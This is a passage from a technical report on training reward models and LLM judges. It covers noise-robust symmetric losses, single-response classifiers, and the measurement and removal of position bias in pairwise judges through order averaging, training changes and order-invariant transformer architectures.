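Nishimori and colleagues use the lemma to justify training with symmetric losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same number K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the expected loss on a pair is

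(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

If each label has probability ε of being wrong, the errors therefore multiply the loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant. When ε is below one half and the same for every pair, the reward model with the lower loss on correct labels also has the lower loss on noisy ones. If ε varies, pairs with higher error rates count for less, which can change which model has the lower loss.

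The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this property. When a model scores one response 3 higher than the other, but the other is labeled the winner, the Bradley-Terry loss is 3.05, while the sigmoid loss is 0.95 and can never exceed 1. A few wrong labels can therefore have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry model when it confidently disagrees with them.

Symmetric losses don't produce calibrated probabilities. If people prefer response a to response b 75% of the time, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so training pushes the difference toward infinity instead of stopping at 1.1, the log-odds of 75%. The scores still rank the responses correctly, but they don't show how strong the preference is.

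In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward, and reversed some of the labels. These are the models' accuracies on new pairs:

| Loss | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

They also compared the two losses in direct preference optimization, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's responses against reference answers. With 40% of labels reversed, the sigmoid loss raised the win rate from 79.6% to 82.1% on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. With the original labels, the gains were smaller, at 1.3 and 3.0 percentage points.

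These results are good evidence that the sigmoid loss tolerates random errors. They don't test the claim about errors that depend on the slot, because the researchers reversed labels at random, regardless of which slot held the better item.

### Training on one response at a time

Sun and colleagues question whether training needs the antisymmetric structure. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. For example, best-of-N selection picks the same response after any transformation of the scores that preserves their order. For policy training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks responses correctly, the best policy under its scores has a higher true reward than the starting policy. The size of the scores still affects how much the policy improves, because it determines their weight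 relative to the penalty.

Sun and colleagues define order consistency, their objective, as the probability that the model and the annotator order a pair the same way. They prove that a model with high enough order consistency must mostly match the true order, but the guarantee is weak. If annotators choose the better response at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, and the model agrees with 99.5% of their labels, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly.

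Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is the classifier mentioned earlier, which takes one response at a time. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one labeled a winner and the other a loser. A response's score is the predicted log-odds that it is a winner. A pair can be ranked wrongly only if at least one of the two predictions is wrong, so the error rate for pairs is at most the sum of the two classification error rates.

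Sun and colleagues describe this as relaxing the antisymmetry constraint, but they relax it only in the training loss. The trained classifier still compares responses by subtracting their scores, so its success doesn't justify letting a pair model's preference depend on the order of the two responses.

The classifier loses information about the opponent. Its score estimates how often a response wins against whatever it was compared with, so a good response that was mostly compared with better ones can score badly. Suppose four responses a, b, c and d have true scores of 3, 2, 0 and −2. Nine in ten of b's comparisons are with a and the rest are with c, while nine in ten of c's are with d and the rest are with b. Response b wins 33% of its comparisons and c wins 80%, so a classifier that learned these rates would rank c above b. Yet b wins 88% of its direct comparisons with c, and a Bradley-Terry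 model with enough labels would recover the right order.

### How the classifier performed

To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. Existing reward models replaced human raters and also supplied the true scores. The probability of a correct label was the sigmoid of β times the gap between the two responses' true scores, so errors were more common when the scores were close. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%.

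Each reward model read embeddings from Gemma 2B and was either a small network or, for some classifiers, a set of decision trees. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 to 40,000 labels, then used each one to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. They measured success by how much this choice improved the true score.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry. They did so at every number of labels tested when β was 1, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

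Real preference labels are probably noisier than that. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair has one right answer and contractors make mistakes independently, each was wrong about 16% of the time, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

The classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry even though the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't have come from handling cycles or other preferences that the formula gets wrong. It more likely came from how the two losses behave with limited, noisy data. Sun and colleagues used one untuned configuration for all the networks, so some of the gap may also come from settings that happened to suit the classifiers. Because they froze the language model that produced the embeddings, the experiments don't show which loss is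 better when developers train the whole model, as they usually do.

The main experiments also favored the classifier because both responses in each comparison were random samples from the same language model, so good responses were no more likely than bad ones to be paired with strong opponents. In preference data where strong systems are mostly compared with other strong systems, the classifier would have to separate the quality of a response from the quality of its opponents, even though its input doesn't include them.

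## Why models that read both responses together depend on their order

A pair model has both responses in its input, so it can compare them directly. To do this, it has to read them as a single text, in which one response must come first.

### What differs between the two slots

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list with information from other tokens, a step called attention. In most models used as judges, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

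Suppose the input contains the prompt, then a, then b, then a request for a verdict. The model builds its representation of a from the prompt and a alone, because b comes later, but its representation of b can also draw on a. If b omits a point that a made, the representation of b can reflect the omission, but the model can't account for a point missing from a until it processes b or the request for a verdict. When b comes first, the roles reverse. The verdict depends on both responses in either order, but the model calculates it differently each time.

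The two responses are also at different distances from the verdict. Many transformers represent word order by making attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. If each response has 300 tokens, the second ends just before the request for a verdict and the first ends 300 tokens earlier. A model may therefore weigh the two responses differently even if each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it.

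Labels can also matter. The first response is usually labeled "A" or "1", and a language model may be more likely to output that label than the alternative, whatever the responses contain. A fixed bias toward "A" adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, like the constant d in Davidson and Beaver's model.

The usual swap test can't separate the effect of a response's label from the effect of its position, because the first response is labeled "A" in both runs. Suppose coming first adds 0.7 to a response's log-odds and the label "A" adds 0.3. Swapping the responses measures only the total, 1.0. An experimenter could separate the two effects by also running the comparison with the first response labeled "B", which would reduce its total advantage to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

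A pair model must distinguish the two slots for its output to indicate which response is better. If it couldn't, f(a,b) would equal f(b,a), and antisymmetry would force every score to be zero. Antisymmetry also requires that swapping the responses change only the sign of the score. A scalar reward model guarantees this by subtracting one response's score from the other's. For a pair model, the two orders are different inputs, and nothing in the design forces f(a,b) to equal −f(b,a).

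Writing an explanation before the verdict may be another source of order effects. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a slight lean toward one slot in the opening sentence could grow into a firm verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers some support for this. It measured how much judgments changed between the two orders, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so extreme order effects were less common without the reasoning. But when judges ranked a whole list of responses, a method with an intermediate reasoning step had the smallest order effects.

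It is unclear how much each of these features contributes. Shaik and colleagues recorded the internal activations of their four judges just before the verdict in one order, then trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether swapping the responses would change the verdict. Given one comparison whose verdict changed and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the one that changed between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50% for guessing.

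The classifier did better than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its verdict, the scores behind that verdict and the lengths of the responses. It also worked on a second benchmark without retraining. So a judge's internal state contains information about whether order will matter before the judge gives a verdict. Shaik and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the judge uses that information, so the experiment doesn't identify what causes the order dependence.

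### When an order effect reverses the verdict

Whatever its cause, the order effect on a pair is its slot part, S. The log-odds in favor of a are A + S when a comes first and A − S when it comes second. The verdict stays the same if these two numbers have the same sign, which means that their product is positive:

(A + S)(A − S) = A² − S²

The product is negative, and the model contradicts itself, exactly when |S| is larger than |A|. If |S| and |A| are equal but not zero, the model has no preference in one of the orders.

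Suppose f(a,b) is 1.5 and f(b,a) is 0.5. Both scores are positive, so the model prefers whichever response comes first. It gives a an 82% chance of winning when a comes first, and b a 62% chance when b comes first. The two parts are

A = (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5

S = (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0

The model has a slight preference for a, but its preference for the first slot is twice as strong.

Because a contradiction requires |S| to exceed |A|, contradictions should be most common on close pairs, where |A| is small. Suppose S is 1.0 for every pair and A follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The model then contradicts itself on 38% of pairs. If the responses in each pair differ more, so that the standard deviation is 4, the share falls to 20%, although the model's preference for the first slot hasn't changed. The contradiction rate depends on the pairs as well as the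 model, so rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

"Close" here means close according to the model. A judge that can't find the error in a faulty proof may have an A near zero even though the other proof is correct. The true difference in quality should predict contradictions only to the extent that the judge can detect it.

### Evidence that contradictions gather on close pairs

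Several studies support this prediction. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to correct order effects in panels of judges, cites earlier work showing that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested the relationship on pairs of scientific papers. A language model compared each pair on 20 hypotheses, such as whether one paper lacked theoretical rigor, then again with the papers swapped. The larger the gap between the papers' review scores, the more of the 20 judgments stayed the same. The effect was statistically significant but weak. A weak effect was to be expected, because the study deliberately used papers with large differences in quality, which left few close pairs, and because a paper's overall review score is only a rough guide to a specific quality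 such as rigor.

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. The benchmark has 250 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect proof for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 50 of the pairs, the incorrect "proof" is Python code, which is easy to spot because it isn't Lean. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare responses, was right in both orders on all 50. Over the whole benchmark, its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 24% of pairs. All of those conflicts were therefore among the other 200 pairs, where the errors are subtler, which makes the rate there 30%.

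The four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. Their verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs and 17% to 38% of MT-Bench pairs, and each judge's rate was lower on MT-Bench. JudgeBench was hard for these judges, which often chose the wrong response even when their verdicts were consistent. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

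A judge's confidence in one order predicts contradictions less reliably. Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict them from the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two possible verdicts. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-8B, ranking a changed verdict as riskier than an unchanged one 74% of the time, but only 52% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. One reason is that a single run measures A + S, not A. In the example above, two thirds of the 1.5 score in favor of a comes from the slot, so the score overstates the judge's preference for a.

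### Measuring order dependence

Suppose a benchmark records which response is better, and the judge compares every pair in both orders and always picks a winner. Each pair then falls into one of four groups. The judge is right both times, is wrong both times, picks the first response both times, or picks the second both times. If R, W, F and L are the shares of pairs in these groups, then

accuracy with the better response first = R + F

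accuracy with the better response second = R + L

share of contradictory verdicts = F + L

The gap between the two accuracies, F − L, is only a minimum for the share of contradictions, which can be much larger. A judge that picks the first response both times on 25% of pairs and the second both times on another 25% has the same accuracy in both orders, yet it gives contradictory verdicts on half the pairs.

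The average of the two accuracies is R + (F + L)/2, so it gives half credit for each contradictory pair. Counting only the pairs the judge gets right in both orders gives contradictory pairs no credit. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

All of these measures count any change of verdict as an order effect. Ulusan and colleagues left random sampling on, so some of the contradictions in their results probably come from the sampling, not the order.

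### How large the effect is

Ulusan and colleagues report the accuracy of each judge with the correct proof first and with the correct proof second. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.0% and 69.7%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built to write proofs rather than compare them, scored 94.9% and 9.8%. They also report the share of pairs that each judge got right in both orders, which is enough to work out all four groups:

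| Judge | Right both times | First both times | Second both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9% | 86% | 0% | 5% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B almost always chose the first proof. When the correct proof came first, its accuracy was 94.9%, the highest of any judge in the comparison in either order. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing.

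Claude Opus 4.5 contradicted itself on about 35% of pairs when their order was swapped. Random sampling may explain some of these contradictions, but it would not favor either position. The judge chose the first-listed proof in both orders two and a half times as often as it chose the second-listed proof in both orders, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven split on this many pairs.

The paper also gives Claude Opus 4.5 a "consistency" of 70.4%, but this is not the share of pairs on which its verdict stayed the same, which was 64.9%. The consistency figures match the share of pairs right in both orders divided by the higher of the two accuracies (59.8/85.0 = 70.4%). The two measures can differ greatly. Gödel-V2-8B, another proof-writing model, has a consistency of 3.7% by this calculation, although swapping the proofs left its result unchanged on 85.2% of pairs.

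The choice of measure also affects whether pair models look better than models that score one response at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it compared the proofs directly, despite the order effect. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders was 77.4%, while scoring the proofs separately gave the correct one the higher score on 70.1% of pairs. Part of this difference may come from ties, which counted as errors when the model scored the proofs separately. Direct comparison looks worse than separate scoring if a pair counts only when the model gets it right in both orders, because contradictory pairs then get no credit and the figure falls to 59.8%.

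Order effects can be just as large in models built to compare responses. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B, two small reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a winner. They ran several benchmarks with the responses in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with a random choice of whether to swap each pair.

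On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other. The average is 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy was 51.0% when the order was random. RRM-7B was right in both orders on at most 29.6% of pairs. If every run produced a winner, it chose different responses in the two orders on at least 46.2% of pairs.

RM-R1-7B was steadier. The version built on Qwen 2.5 changed most on InfoBench, another test of instruction following, where its accuracy was 81.8% in one order and 69.9% in the other. Some of that change may be noise, because a random mixture of the two orders scored 71.3% when it should score near their average of 75.9%.

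On a third benchmark, FollowBench, the same model's accuracy was 57.1% in one order and 56.3% in the other. These similar accuracies don't show that its verdicts were consistent, because swapping the responses can make some correct verdicts wrong and about as many wrong verdicts correct. If a benchmark puts the better response in each slot equally often, even a judge that always chooses the first response will have the same accuracy in both orders.

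*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this problem by checking antisymmetry on each pair. It counts every case in which the second verdict is not the exact reverse of the first. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite violated the condition 25.3% of the time, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 44.4% and Llama3-8B-Instruct 76.2%. A judge that picked a winner at random would violate the condition on half the pairs, and one that chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie would do so on two thirds. Llama3-8B-Instruct exceeded both rates, so it must have favored an answer because of its position on many pairs.

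Models that judge images have the same problem. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested models that compare two pictures and found gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points between the two orders. The gaps were similar across model sizes, which the paper takes as evidence that a lack of capacity isn't the cause.

The results on text also suggest that larger or newer models are not reliably more consistent. Shaik and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B contradicted itself on 37% of JudgeBench pairs and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 32%. On the Lean proofs, GPT-4o kept the same verdict 47.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 51.3%, and several smaller models built for judging did better than both. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these figures don't measure order effects in the best judges of late 2026.

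### Which slot judges favor

Early studies of language-model judges mostly found a preference for the response shown first. Zheng and colleagues reported this in 2023 for most of the judges they tested. *JudgeLM* (2023) found the same preference in a model trained specifically for judging, so the effect wasn't limited to general chatbots. Most of the judges in *FormalRewardBench* also favored the first proof.

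Some judges strongly favor the second slot. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, asked three models which of two summaries was better, in both orders and with the option of a tie. These are the pairs on which each model's verdict changed:

| Judge | Changed verdicts | First both times | Second both times | Tie in one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
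| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

*BayesJudge* also estimates a single slot term for each judge. In this report's notation, the estimates correspond to an S of about −4.7 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With these values, a judge that has no preference between two summaries but must pick a winner would choose the second 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively.

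The estimates rely on S being the same for every pair, which may not be true. The judges had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so Claude-Haiku-4.5 might behave differently with another prompt.

The favored slot can also change from one study to another. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary by ten to one in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) most of its verdicts favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to dismiss. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also found that the rate of contradictions varied substantially across both datasets and models. A developer who measures a judge's slot preference on one task therefore can't assume the same correction will work on another.

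### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Swapping the responses can show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may still be wrong. On the Lean proofs, Selene-1-70B gave the same verdict in both orders on 78% of pairs, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Selene was wrong in both orders on 34% of pairs, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an agreement score of 98.4% between the two orders but was never right in both. Ulusan and colleagues describe it as consistently selecting the wrong proof. If that were literally true, reversing its verdicts would produce by far the best judge in the comparison. It may be more likely that many of its outputs contained no usable verdict and counted as wrong in both orders, in which case its agreement score doesn't measure judgment.

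Consistent verdicts are still more reliable than contradictory ones, half of which are wrong. But the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were wrong on 31% to 40% of the JudgeBench pairs where swapping the responses didn't change their verdicts.

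## Methods for removing the effect of order

Changes to training can shrink the slot part S of a pair model's score, but no training method guarantees that S is zero for a particular pair. Running the model in both orders, changing its architecture, or scoring each response alone gives stronger guarantees.

### Shuffling and swapping the training data

The simplest method is to make position uninformative during training, either by shuffling the two responses in each pair or by including every pair in both orders with the label reversed. Jiang, Ren and Lin shuffled their training pairs for this reason in *LLM-Blender* (2023), which introduced the design behind PairRM. If the better response comes first as often as second, a constant preference for one position raises the training loss, so training pushes that preference toward zero.

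The average slot part can reach zero even when individual pairs have large ones. Suppose S is 1.0 on half of all pairs and −1.0 on the other half, so the model favors neither slot overall. A pair's verdicts still conflict whenever |S| is larger than |A|, whatever the sign of S. They therefore conflict as often as they would if S were 1.0 on every pair, which was 38% of the time in the earlier example.

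Training on balanced data doesn't always remove a model's average preference for one slot. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a pair model to judge Chinese creative writing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, kept 500 pairs that it judged correctly both times, and fine-tuned their model on the resulting 1,000 judgments. These judgments favored each slot equally often and contained no contradictions, yet the fine-tuned model tended to score the second response higher. This bias can't simply have come from Claude, which had favored the first response about 60% of the time.

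Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tested whether swapped copies add anything to shuffling. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge, with a reward for each correct verdict. One version saw each of 22,000 training pairs in a single random order, and another saw every pair in both orders. These are the shares of pairs on which swapping the responses changed the verdict:

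| Training | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 36.8% | 27.7% |

The swapped copies made no difference on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs of answers to tasks with checkable solutions. The improvement on JudgeBench is about 18 of its 350 pairs, so some of it may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues report better results for Rubric-ARM, a judge they trained on shuffled pairs. On six test sets, its accuracy differed by at most 1.8 points between the two orders, compared with up to 46.2 points for RRM-7B. They credit the shuffling, but they did not train an unshuffled version for comparison. Part of the stability may come from Rubric-ARM writing a list of criteria from the prompt alone before it reads either response, so the order can't affect the criteria. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also uses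 written criteria, had an average gap of only 2.5 points without any reinforcement learning. As with other accuracy gaps, these could be small even if a judge contradicts itself when pairs are swapped, because the contradictions can cancel out.

### Rewarding agreement

A reward for each correct verdict gives a judge little reason to be consistent on pairs it can't tell apart. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tried a stricter reward. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and gave the judge a reward of 1 only if it was right in both. The expected reward on a pair where the judge has no idea which response is better shows the difference:

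| Strategy | Reward per correct verdict | Reward only if right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first response | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guess separately in each order | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Guess once and choose the same response in both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stricter reward discourages the judge from favoring a slot, but it also encourages the judge to stick to an arbitrary choice. The results on PPE Correctness fit this analysis. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But accuracy averaged over the two orders went from 58.8% to 58.3%, and the published accuracies imply that the share of pairs judged correctly in neither order rose from about 21% to 27%. The reward thus replaced contradictions with consistent verdicts that were wrong about as often as right.

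It also left a slot preference on JudgeBench. The judge was right in only one order on 19% of pairs and in only the other order on 7%. These two shares should be roughly equal for a judge with no overall slot preference.

Jia and colleagues reweighted correct verdicts during reinforcement learning. Without this change, the share of verdicts favoring the first response moved toward 50% but kept varying from batch to batch. The reweighting gives a correct verdict more weight if it favors the position chosen less often in the batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favor the first response, a correct verdict for a first response gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and a correct verdict for a second response gets 60/50 = 1.2. Wrong verdicts keep their usual weight. With the reweighting, the variation between batches visibly shrank.

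A batch's share of first choices doesn't measure how often the judge contradicts itself, because opposite slot preferences on different pairs can cancel out. Some variation between batches is also normal. If each batch contains 100 pairs in random order, even a perfect judge's share of first choices has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because the number of better responses that come first varies by chance. The share should be constant only if every batch has equal numbers of better responses in the two slots. Testing whether the weighting made individual verdicts more consistent would require comparing how often verdicts change when the responses are swapped, with and without the weighting.

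### Running the model in both orders

Order averaging gives an exact guarantee for any pair model, however it was trained. Run the model on (a,b) and on (b,a), and keep only the antisymmetric part:

A(a,b) = ½[f(a,b) − f(b,a)]

Swapping a and b reverses the subtraction, so A(b,a) = −A(a,b). The proof assumes only that f is deterministic. If the judge samples its answers at random, repeating a comparison can give a different result, although neither position has an advantage on average.

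This method requires running the model twice on every pair. It also can't improve the underlying judgment. As explained earlier, removing the slot part never raises a convex loss, but it can lower accuracy.

A developer can average probabilities instead of log-odds. Take the earlier example, in which f(a,b) is 1.5 and f(b,a) is 0.5. Averaging the log-odds gives A = 0.5, a probability of 0.62 that a wins. In probabilities, a wins with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 when it comes second, and these average 0.60. This version is antisymmetric too, because

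½[P(a,b) + 1 − P(b,a)] + ½[P(b,a) + 1 − P(a,b)] = 1

Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities always pick the same winner, since both favor a exactly when f(a,b) is larger than f(b,a). When A and the slot part S are both nonzero, averaging probabilities gives a less confident result, closer to 1/2, and the difference grows as S moves further from zero. With A still at 0.5 and S at −4.7, the value estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5 in *BayesJudge*, averaging log-odds again gives 0.62, while averaging probabilities gives 0.505.

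Whether to average log-odds or probabilities depends on why order affects the judgment. If order adds a constant to the log-odds, as in Davidson and Beaver's model, averaging log-odds recovers the preference exactly, while averaging probabilities understates it. If a large order effect is a sign that the judge had trouble with the pair, the average of the probabilities may be closer to the truth, because it is more cautious.

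PairRM's design shows why the second run is needed. The network reads both responses together and gives each a score, and the pair score is the difference between the two. That looks like the subtraction in a scalar reward model, but here both scores come from a text in which one response precedes the other, so each can depend on the order. Jiang, Ren and Lin therefore run their model on every pair in both orders and rank response i by

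sum over all j of [f(i,j) − f(j,i)]

This is twice the sum of i's antisymmetric parts, so every slot part cancels. With 16 responses it takes 240 runs. Their faster alternative keeps the best response so far and compares it with the next one in both orders, which takes 30 runs. These comparisons are also antisymmetric, but if the preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on which response starts. The full sum worked best in their experiments and became the default. LLM-Blender's model card describes PairRM as a newer version of this ranker that reads up to 412 tokens of each response, up from 128.

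### When the two verdicts disagree

Many judges return only a verdict, with no log-odds to average. If a response gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its average over both orders is 1, 0.5 or 0, and contradictory verdicts become a tie. Xu and colleagues use this average as a reward when they train a policy against their judge. Another of Jiang, Ren and Lin's ranking methods also turns a contradiction into a tie, because it counts wins over both orders and each response gets one.

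Such a tie can mean two different things. If A is 0.05 and S is 0.2, the judge has almost no preference between the responses and even a small slot part is enough to reverse the verdict, so calling this a tie is reasonable. But if A is 2 and S is 3, response a has a 99% chance of winning when it comes first, and b has a 73% chance when b comes first. The first response still wins both times, but averaging the log-odds puts a's chance of winning at 88%. Here the tie is a failed measurement, because the slot part hid a clear preference.

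The verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases. If a judge's slot part is usually small, its ties are good evidence of indifference. But a judge with S near −4.7 contradicts itself on every pair where its own preference is weaker than about 99 to 1, so its ties are very weak evidence about the responses. An explicit verdict of "tie" in both orders is better evidence that the judge has no preference.

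More detailed verdicts preserve some of the lost information. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose scientific hypotheses, has a judge choose from five grades, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and averages the grades from the two orders. If the judge rates response a much better in one order and slightly worse in the other, a gets (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 rather than a tie. The benchmark also records whether both verdicts favored the same side, so a reader can tell a contradiction from two verdicts of "about equal".

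Another option is to discard contradictory pairs, as Xu and colleagues do when they use their judge to label data for direct preference optimization. The remaining labels should be more reliable. But contradictions are concentrated in pairs of responses that are close in quality, so the filter also removes many of the comparisons that would teach fine distinctions.

Counting disagreement as a loss reintroduces the asymmetry that averaging removes. Jia and colleagues compare each response from their policy with a reference response, and when they use several votes, they give +1 only if the response wins every vote and −1 otherwise. If the votes on a and b are split, each response gets −1 when the other is the reference. Antisymmetry requires the two rewards to sum to zero, so giving 0 for split votes would satisfy it. Jia and colleagues leave open whether split votes should get 0 or −1. A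 penalty may still be useful if the developer wants to reward only clear improvements, but it then reflects caution about changing the policy rather than a preference between the two responses.

### Architectures that ignore the order

Several research groups have changed how a transformer reads its input, so that rearranging certain passages can't change the output. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, replace the two features that make order matter: the numbers that give each token's position, and the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. For a prompt of 10 tokens followed by responses of 300 and 200 tokens, their method works as follows:

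1. Remove the ordinary position numbers.
2. Remove the causal mask from the input, so that every input token can attend to every other. The model now sees a bag of words in no order at all.
3. Add new position numbers that start from the same point for each response. The prompt takes positions 0 to 9, both responses start at 10, and the text after them resumes at 510, its ordinary position.
4. Block attention between the two responses. Otherwise, because the responses share position numbers, the model couldn't tell "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great".

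Swapping the responses now leaves each token with the same position number and the same set of tokens to attend to. Each layer, in turn, therefore computes the same result for each token, and the swap changes only where that result is stored. The verdict comes from tokens that attend to both responses as a set, so it stays the same.

The altered input is unfamiliar to an ordinary language model, so Egressy and Stühmer had to fine-tune theirs. They also needed higher numerical precision, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how a computer rounds the sum. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, their models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuned ones when the options were in random order, and did much better when an adversary chose the order. They argue that multiple-choice questions are representative of judging, but long responses are harder, and step 4 has a drawback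 there because the model must represent each response without reference to the other and can compare them only afterwards.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that keeps attention between the responses and makes it run both ways. When tokens in one response attend to the other, PINE numbers the positions as if the other response came first. For tokens after both responses, it places the response that gets more attention when position is ignored closer to them. These choices depend on the content of the responses, not their original order. PINE needs no training, but in the paper's unoptimized code it took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is roughly the time needed to run both orders.

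They tested PINE on RewardBench and emphasize gains of 8 to 10 points on its reasoning questions for most models. The comparison was with ordinary judging in shuffled order, which should score about the average of the two fixed orders. Often it scored much less:

| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
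| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Llama-3-8B averages 73.2% over the two fixed orders, almost the same as its score with PINE. Across the nine models tested, PINE's mean gain on reasoning is 7.1 points over the shuffled scores but only 3.6 over the average of the fixed orders. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a shuffled score below both fixed-order scores, so the smaller estimate seems safer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried running both orders on two models. PINE beat that method by 4 to 5 points on reasoning but by less than a point on the whole benchmark.

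Blocking attention between responses without retraining worked badly. An earlier method that did this scored 61.7% on the whole benchmark with Llama-3-8B, compared with 66.7% for PINE. The cause may be the loss of direct comparison or the unfamiliar input. Other work points to the second explanation. McIlroy-Young, Olson and Brown (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, presented Set-Based Prompting, which provably removes order dependence from already trained models. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addressed the resulting loss of accuracy by fine-tuning models on inputs in the new format. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, also blame the mismatch with training, and change the position numbers as little as possible. A separate part of their system routes inputs according to whether order should matter.

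An order-invariant judge isn't automatically antisymmetric, because the labels it uses to name the winner can affect its verdict. If the responses are labeled "A" and "B", the architecture guarantees the same verdict whichever labeled response comes first, but exchanging the labels could change it. In the earlier example, coming first added 0.7 to a response's log-odds and the label "A" added 0.3. The new architecture removes only the 0.7. Egressy and Stühmer remove the numbers from their multiple-choice options, which is practical when the model can answer by repeating a short option but impractical when a judge would have to repeat a 300-token response. Running the comparison again with the labels exchanged would remove the remaining effect, but it takes more compute.

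### Scoring each response alone

A judge that reasons in writing can avoid order effects the way a scalar reward model does, by scoring one response at a time. Jiang, Ren and Lin argue instead for comparing responses directly, as PairRM does, because good language models often produce responses that differ only slightly, and even people find it hard to grade such responses one at a time.

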